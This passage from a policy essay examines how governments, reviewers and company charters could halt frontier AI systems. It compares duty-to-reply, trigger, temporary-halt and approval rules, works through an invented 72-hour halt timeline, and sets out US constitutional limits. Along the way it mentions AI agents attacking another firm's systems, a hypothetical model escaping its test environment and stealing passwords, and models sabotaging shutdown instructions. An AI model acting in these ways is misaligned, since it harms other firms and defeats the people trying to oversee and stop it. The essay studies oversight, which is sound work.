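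The Trump administration's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 had no legal force either, but OpenAI apparently complied. On 24 June 2026 Altman told employees that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. According to Stan, he said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

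OpenAI released a preview that month and the full model in July, according to Forlini's chronology. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI having complied, though the company might have planned a preview anyway. If the government did approve each customer, it used a power that no statute had given it. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of wider sales and kept the goodwill of a government that buys AI and can regulate it. Refusing would have been risky, because if someone had then used the model in an attack, the attack would have looked like the result of ignoring a warning.

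The request shows how quickly a government can obtain a modest delay. But the government published no criteria and set no time limit, and a rejected customer had no obvious way to appeal. An administration could use the same method to favour its allies, and a company that felt more secure, or did less business with the government, could decline. OpenAI's cooperation over a short preview is also little evidence of how it would respond if asked to abandon the model.

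### Who should have the last word

The EU and California both leave the final decision to accountable officials. Californians elect their attorney general, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that a halt is only partly a technical question. Unelected experts, such as the 60 members of the EU's panel, can estimate how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is worth taking for a useful product, or whether Europe should accept a trade dispute over a halt.

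Experts may also make the same mistakes as one another. People who choose to study AI risk probably find it more alarming than their colleagues do, so a majority of them may object too often. This is a reason to let an official check their findings. The official's decision also gives the company something definite to challenge in court.

This defence assumes that people can see what the official decided. When the AI Office closes an alert without giving reasons, nobody outside can tell whether it thought the experts were wrong, or agreed with them but feared retaliation from Washington. Voters might want to punish someone for the second, since it would be a political choice rather than a judgement on the evidence. Some confidentiality is necessary during an investigation, because it protects innocent companies from damaging rumours and keeps guilty ones from destroying evidence. It is harder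 to justify once the official has decided to take no action.

Officials also answer to only some of the people at risk. A model that California fails to stop could cause damage in Kenya or Japan, whose residents don't elect California's attorney general, so even a conscientious official may wait too long. Elections can also lead officials to act too readily, since a prosecutor may gain votes by suing an unpopular company over a speculative danger, even if a panel of experts would have advised against it.

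The two sides disagree most about how much harm waiting does. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and in December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Months of investigation are reasonable before a government imposes a large fine, because the public is no less safe if the company pays later, but they are much less reasonable while a dangerous activity continues. The argument for leaving the final decision to accountable officials is therefore strong for a permanent recall, which is expensive and hard to undo, but weaker for a short halt while those officials decide, since they can lift it if the experts turn out to be wrong.

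## Designing a body that can halt an AI system

Lawmakers and company founders who want a reviewer to be able to halt an AI system can choose from at least six rules, and can combine several of them. The table lists the rules by how dependent they leave the reviewer on the executor, from most to least.

| Option | Rule | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
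| Duty to reply | The reviewer publishes its finding, and the executor must answer with reasons by a deadline. | The executor ignores the finding | Fluent replies that change nothing | An executor whom nobody punishes for a bad answer |
| Trigger | The executor must take a set step when a measurement crosses a set line. | The executor keeps asking for more evidence | The company manages the measurement instead of the danger | Whoever takes or defines the measurement |
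| Temporary halt | The reviewer may stop an activity for a few days, and the executor may lift the halt only by giving reasons. | Harm occurs while the executor is deciding | The reviewer acts hastily on weak evidence | An executor who waits for the halt to expire |
| Second enforcer | If the executor does not act, another named actor may enforce the finding. | One unwilling executor blocks every halt | Each enforcer waits for the other, or one sues for political gain | A judge who rejects the case |
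| Approval right | The company may not begin a listed activity until the reviewer consents. | The company acts first and leaves others to undo it | Backlogs, and activities that the company renames to avoid review | A company that goes ahead anyway, or whoever can amend the list |
| Direct power to halt | The reviewer may order a halt that lasts until the reviewer or a court lifts it. | Any executor refuses | Mistaken or political halts that are hard to correct | A court, or whoever appoints and funds the reviewer |

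### Replies and triggers

The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is weaker than a duty to reply. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. The accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the month and "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, the company under review also decides whether to act on them.

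*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk committees at only three of 12 AI providers. In most cases, the chief executive had wide discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each company begin by publishing a map of who can stop what, who can override them and who must be told of an override. A company can do this without anyone else's agreement. Under the proposal, an answer is acceptable only if it names a decision-maker, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested, or admits that nobody has. This would make it harder for a company to answer with general assurances. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

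Triggers go further than a duty to reply because they are meant to remove the executor's freedom to refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which plans safeguards for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, recommends "tripwire capabilities". If a model showed one, the project would have to stop development or deployment until it had effective safeguards. Bank supervisors found that a trigger helps little if the measure it relies on changes only after the damage is done, so a tripwire must detect a capability before anyone can use it.

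Who decides whether an AI system has crossed a threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that many leave this decision to the regulated company. Only two risk triggers, one in Korea and one in Vietnam, do not depend on the company's judgement. Even a clear trigger may not produce a decision to stop. Airline rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach, but according to a study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of cases. Most of the landings that pilots continue presumably end well, which makes the rule easy to ignore the next time.

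Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a trigger based on unfinished work rather than danger. Each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. It would also commit in advance to the checks it must complete before its next major step. It is easier to verify whether a team has finished a test than whether a model is dangerous. Because a company could define the tests too narrowly, an independent body would define them. Checking can take a long time even for people with full access. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic.

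### A halt that lasts a few days

Several recent proposals would allow a temporary halt while people interpret such a signal, but they differ over who can start it and who can extend it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would let any staff member who fears an imminent and extreme risk trigger the first pause, and would require approval from increasingly senior people for longer pauses. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor impose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. Perez proposes government orders that expire unless the agency shows again that they are necessary.

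Making halts expire is the main protection against false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier numerical example examined 1,000 activities and issued 135 warnings, 95 of them mistaken. If every warning led to a three-day halt, harmless activities would lose 285 days, or about seven days for each of the 40 dangerous activities it caught. If the halts were permanent, 95 harmless activities would end. A reviewer whose warnings are mostly wrong may therefore still deserve the power to impose short halts.

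But brief halts can also do damage. In 2013 a fire broke out on a parked oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut down the locomotive, as railway instructions directed, but its engine had been supplying the air brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez uses the case to show that an order to stop a system must also specify what state to leave it in. An AI agent might be managing deliveries to hospitals when the order arrives, so the company would need a backup ready to take over.

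### One warning and two ministers

In an invented country, an AI safety board may halt certain activities for 72 hours. The technology minister must confirm or lift the halt within 48 hours and publish reasons. A confirmed halt lasts another 14 days, but the minister may end it earlier. If the minister lifts the halt in the first 48 hours, the company must wait 24 hours before restarting. If the minister lifts it or says nothing, the public prosecutor may ask a judge to extend the halt by up to ten days. The halt expires if the minister doesn't confirm it and no judge extends it.

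At 06:00 on a Monday, an evaluation shows that a company's new model has left its test environment and copied passwords from another firm. The board's staff repeat the test and get the same result. At 10:00 the board orders the company to stop running the model as an agent, cut its internet access and preserve the logs.

| Time | Hour | Willing minister | Unwilling minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 0 | The halt begins | The halt begins |
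| Monday 18:00 | 8 | The company sends its logs and objections | The company sends its logs and objections |
| Tuesday 11:00 | 25 | Government engineers repeat the test | The minister postpones a meeting |
| Wednesday 09:00 | 47 | The minister confirms the halt and publishes reasons | The minister has not replied |
| Wednesday 10:00 | 48 | The company begins repairs | The deadline passes, but the halt stands |
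| Wednesday 15:00 | 53 | Repairs continue | The prosecutor asks a judge for an extension |
| Thursday 09:00 | 71 | Repairs continue | The judge hears both sides |
| Thursday 10:00 | 72 | The confirmed halt continues | The halt expires unless the judge has extended it |
| Following Tuesday 14:00 | 196 | The repaired model passes, and the minister lifts the halt | If the judge extended the halt, it can last until Sunday |

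The willing minister would probably have stopped the model without the board's order, but only after two days of enquiries. The temporary halt prevented harm during those two days.

An unwilling minister can still defeat the halt by not answering. The reversed default lasts only until Thursday morning, and then silence again allows the activity to continue. Only the prosecutor can prevent this, by asking a court for an extension. Suppose prosecutors do so in 70% of such cases and judges grant the extension in time in 60% of those, so that the halt outlasts the first 72 hours in 42% of cases. In the rest, the company restarts on Thursday, though the public has gained three days and knows that the minister did not answer.

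Lawmakers could let the halt continue until the judge rules. This would keep the halt from expiring because the court was slow, but a prosecutor could then prolong a poorly justified halt just by filing papers. An upper limit of, say, five days would reduce both problems.

A more determined minister might lift the halt on Monday afternoon, saying that the test was unrealistic. The 24-hour wait is meant to give the prosecutor until Tuesday afternoon to reach a judge, who can check whether the minister's reason fits the evidence without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

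The board also needs a rule against repeating the same halt on the same evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt, as Perez recounts. An AI reviewer with the power to halt a system for three days could similarly halt it permanently by reissuing the order. The first ruling also suggests that a halt is more likely to survive in court if it names a particular model and activity than if it covers a whole industry.

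### Permission in advance

An approval right means an activity cannot lawfully begin without consent, so nobody has to catch a dangerous activity in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route to such a system. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs for the most advanced models. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as companies do for rocket launches. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends licensing on the model of the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. A developer would have to make its safety case before starting development, when it had spent little money and had no customers to disappoint.

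When activities need approval, the reviewer has to examine harmless ones too. If five teams can each finish one review a week, they complete 260 a year. A law that required approval for 1,000 activities would leave 740 waiting, and the reviewer would halt most of them without finding anything wrong. So the list of activities that need approval has to be short. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three for their supervisor's stop power: training above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

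Voting rules can reflect how reversible a decision is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a simple majority for low-risk, reversible decisions and a larger one for decisions that may be irreversible. By that logic, a three-day halt should need far fewer votes than the release of a model that anyone can copy. The EU's expert panel does nearly the opposite, requiring 31 of its 60 members to agree even to send a warning.

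Private reviewers could also grant approval. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private regulators, from which developers could choose to seek certification. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. To guard against capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the companies it reviews, the commission could revoke the licence of a regulator that negligently ignores violations. But a regulator that needs customers has a reason to be lenient, like the auditors whom the Gujarat plants hired. A developer that disliked a refusal could also leave the scheme and give up the legal protection.

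### Direct orders

In June 2026 the US government used something close to a direct power to halt an AI system. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

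The order relied on export-control powers. Officials pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic obeyed but argued that the weakness was narrow and already known. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It then trained a filter that blocked the method, and restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Perez treats the episode as evidence that officials will improvise a halt when no law provides for one. The episode also shows that a direct order can stop a leading model at once, though this halt lasted less than three weeks and the company needed the government's goodwill.

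The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced that July, would give such a power a clearer legal basis. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to limit, suspend or shut down a system after a defined incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. A company could request reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill, which has not become law, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power and earn at least $500 million a year.

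A company that defies an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so if a full shutdown stopped those sales, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The company would also have to consider lawsuits and its reputation. Even so, lawmakers may need penalties that grow with a company's sales.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that officials were more likely to misuse it, and that a federal standard could create "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet without trying to exceed. The speed objection has some force, since the Hugging Face attack took place over a weekend, but it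 is less convincing when a company keeps running the same tests for weeks after a warning, as OpenAI did. The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss, because a secretary who can shut down one company's product can also threaten to do so for political reasons.

A body with direct power may also answer to nobody. Perez would require it to give reasons for each order and state the conditions for resuming. Each order would also expire and be open to prompt review in court. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the supervisor should record its decisions not to act, so that others can examine its failures to act as well as its halts. Lawmakers who want an elected official to have the last word can let that official lift a halt with published reasons, but this turns the direct power back into a temporary one.

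Another objection is that rivals, whom the order does not bind, will carry on and overtake the company that stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this for agreements on training and release, and would bring those stops into force only after a set number of companies had signed. Stopping one company does achieve little if the aim is to slow the whole industry, but a halt meant to keep that company's agents from breaking into other firms' computers works whatever its rivals do. The length of the halt matters too, because a company that loses three days is unlikely to lose its place in the market.

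The second objection is that staff and investors may leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians who overreach applies mainly to private arrangements, because employees cannot cancel a government order by resigning and a competitor in the same country would be subject to the same law. Companies could still move their work abroad, as drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico after the 2010 suspension. Moving a research team may be easier because its work isn't tied to an oil field, but a company would still need large data centres in the new country and access to customers in the old one.

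A halt that rests only on a contract is much easier for a company to evade. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the company could withdraw, restructure or move the work beyond the contract's reach when a stop threatened something valuable. They want investors, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business. Those firms would then also enforce the halt, though many of them profit from the product and would share the company's reluctance to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a contract as a way to gain experience while legislators write a law.

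### What American law allows

Congress can create a power to halt AI systems, but it cannot keep that power for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ended Congress's veto over agency decisions. The House of Representatives had cancelled immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after his student visa expired. Congress can make this kind of change to people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president, so a law could not let one chamber or a committee impose or lift a halt. Congress could require an agency to report a decision and then wait for a set period, which would give Congress time to pass a law.

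Under a 1985 budget law, a reviewer's findings bound the president. If the deficit was set to exceed a target, the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, calculated the necessary spending cuts, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement because Congress could remove the comptroller general, and an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO can therefore investigate an AI company and publish what it finds, but Congress cannot give it the power to halt a model. In 1987 Congress gave the budget calculation to the president's own budget office, which solved the constitutional problem but made the reviewer dependent on the president.

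In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that election commissioners chosen by congressional leaders could not enforce the law. To halt an AI system, a federal reviewer must therefore either sit in the executive branch, where the president or another executive official normally appoints its members, or persuade a court to order the halt. Since 2020 the Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect senior officials from dismissal, so fixed terms might not protect a federal AI reviewer from a president who wants the halted product to continue. A private auditor could not easily take the reviewer's place, because Congress cannot give regulatory power to a private body unless an agency supervises it.

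Within these limits, Congress has considerable choice. Perez compares three existing powers. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Labor Department must ask a court to act. The federal environmental regulator may issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court first is not practicable. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX immediately in March 2019, before investigators had established why two of the aircraft had crashed, and let it fly again only after specifying the repairs and training required. An agency that could halt an AI system for 72 hours would have a weaker power than either the environmental or the aviation regulator.

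State governments have their own constitutions, and *Chadha* and *Bowsher* do not restrict how a state legislature divides power among state officials. California or New York could therefore try designs that Congress could not, as long as those designs did not conflict with federal law.

The main limit on company founders is the board's power to manage the company. Delaware law lets a company's charter make exceptions to this power, so the charter is the safest place for an outside reviewer's approval right. An approval right in an ordinary contract is easier to challenge on the ground that the directors have given away a decision that belongs to them. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions without a named person's consent, so it may help if the reviewer owns at least one share. A committee of directors avoids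 most of these difficulties, but its members belong to the board that may have to act against the company.

A charter can also protect the power to halt a system from amendment. Amending the charter normally requires board approval and a stockholder vote, and if the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class must usually agree. A reviewer that holds all the shares of such a class can block the amendment. Drafters should extend the protection to mergers, because Delaware courts have allowed a merger to remove such rights when the charter did not mention mergers.

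### What every option needs

The six rules work only if the reviewer can see internal testing as well as finished products. Drafters can easily miss this. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face attack, but its emergency provisions generally cover behaviour outside controlled tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the attack would not necessarily have triggered them. A reviewer should be able to inspect test arrangements, read incident logs and hear from employees without a manager present. The reviewer also needs the company to report escapes quickly. The bill allows 15 days, five times as long as the halt in the worked example.

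The company must also be able to stop the system when ordered to. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept. What was missing was mostly the technical means for AI agents, and mostly the legal authority for economic and informational harms. The classifications are rough, but a plausible explanation is that when a company stops a model from producing new output, the program around it may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the company shuts down the server that runs the program, someone may restart it elsewhere. An order may therefore have to reach a model developer, a business customer and a cloud provider together. Each also needs a way to verify the order, or an impostor could shut down a hospital's systems with a false one.

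The reviewer needs its own technical staff and lawyers. In the worked example, the prosecutor had five hours between the minister's deadline and the court filing, which is enough time only if the board's lawyers have already put the evidence in a form a judge can use. How the reviewer is funded also matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a fund that all participating companies contribute to, and making staff wait before taking a job with a company they supervised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also examines alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. Similarly, at NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on.

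However, separating experts from enforcers leaves the enforcer dependent on another body to tell it when to act. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that Britain might leave its AI Security Institute as a source of expertise and create an independent regulator to enforce the rules. Some people fear that if the institute could punish companies, they would cooperate less with its scientists. Under this arrangement, the institute and the regulator would need an agreed deadline for passing on warnings.

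Secure appointments require more than fixed terms. The WTO's Appellate Body and the Federal Election Commission both stopped working because nobody filled their empty seats. A law could let members stay until their successors arrive, and let a court or another named body fill any seat that has been vacant for 60 days. An official who wants a weak reviewer could then no longer get one by doing nothing. For a federal body with the power to halt an AI system, the Constitution would limit who could make the substitute appointment.

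A reviewer's powers most need protection from amendment while a halt is in force. A government or company should not be able to change those powers on Tuesday to release a model that the reviewer stopped on Monday. A simple safeguard is a rule that any change takes effect only after several months and does not apply to cases that have already begun. A legislature can still repeal this rule, but it has to do so openly. A company that writes the rule into its charter can make repeal depend on the reviewer's consent.

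Finally, the reviewer has to use its power in small cases before a large one arrives. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a stop nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They would not judge a reviewer by its number of halts, since many halts may mean the company's own controls are poor. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

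Practice may also help people use something as simple as an emergency stop button. In February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind passengers of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence that reminders work, but drills are easy to run. An AI reviewer could order an unannounced one-hour halt of a minor internal system every few months, time how long the company takes to comply, and check whether the minister and the prosecutor answer their phones.
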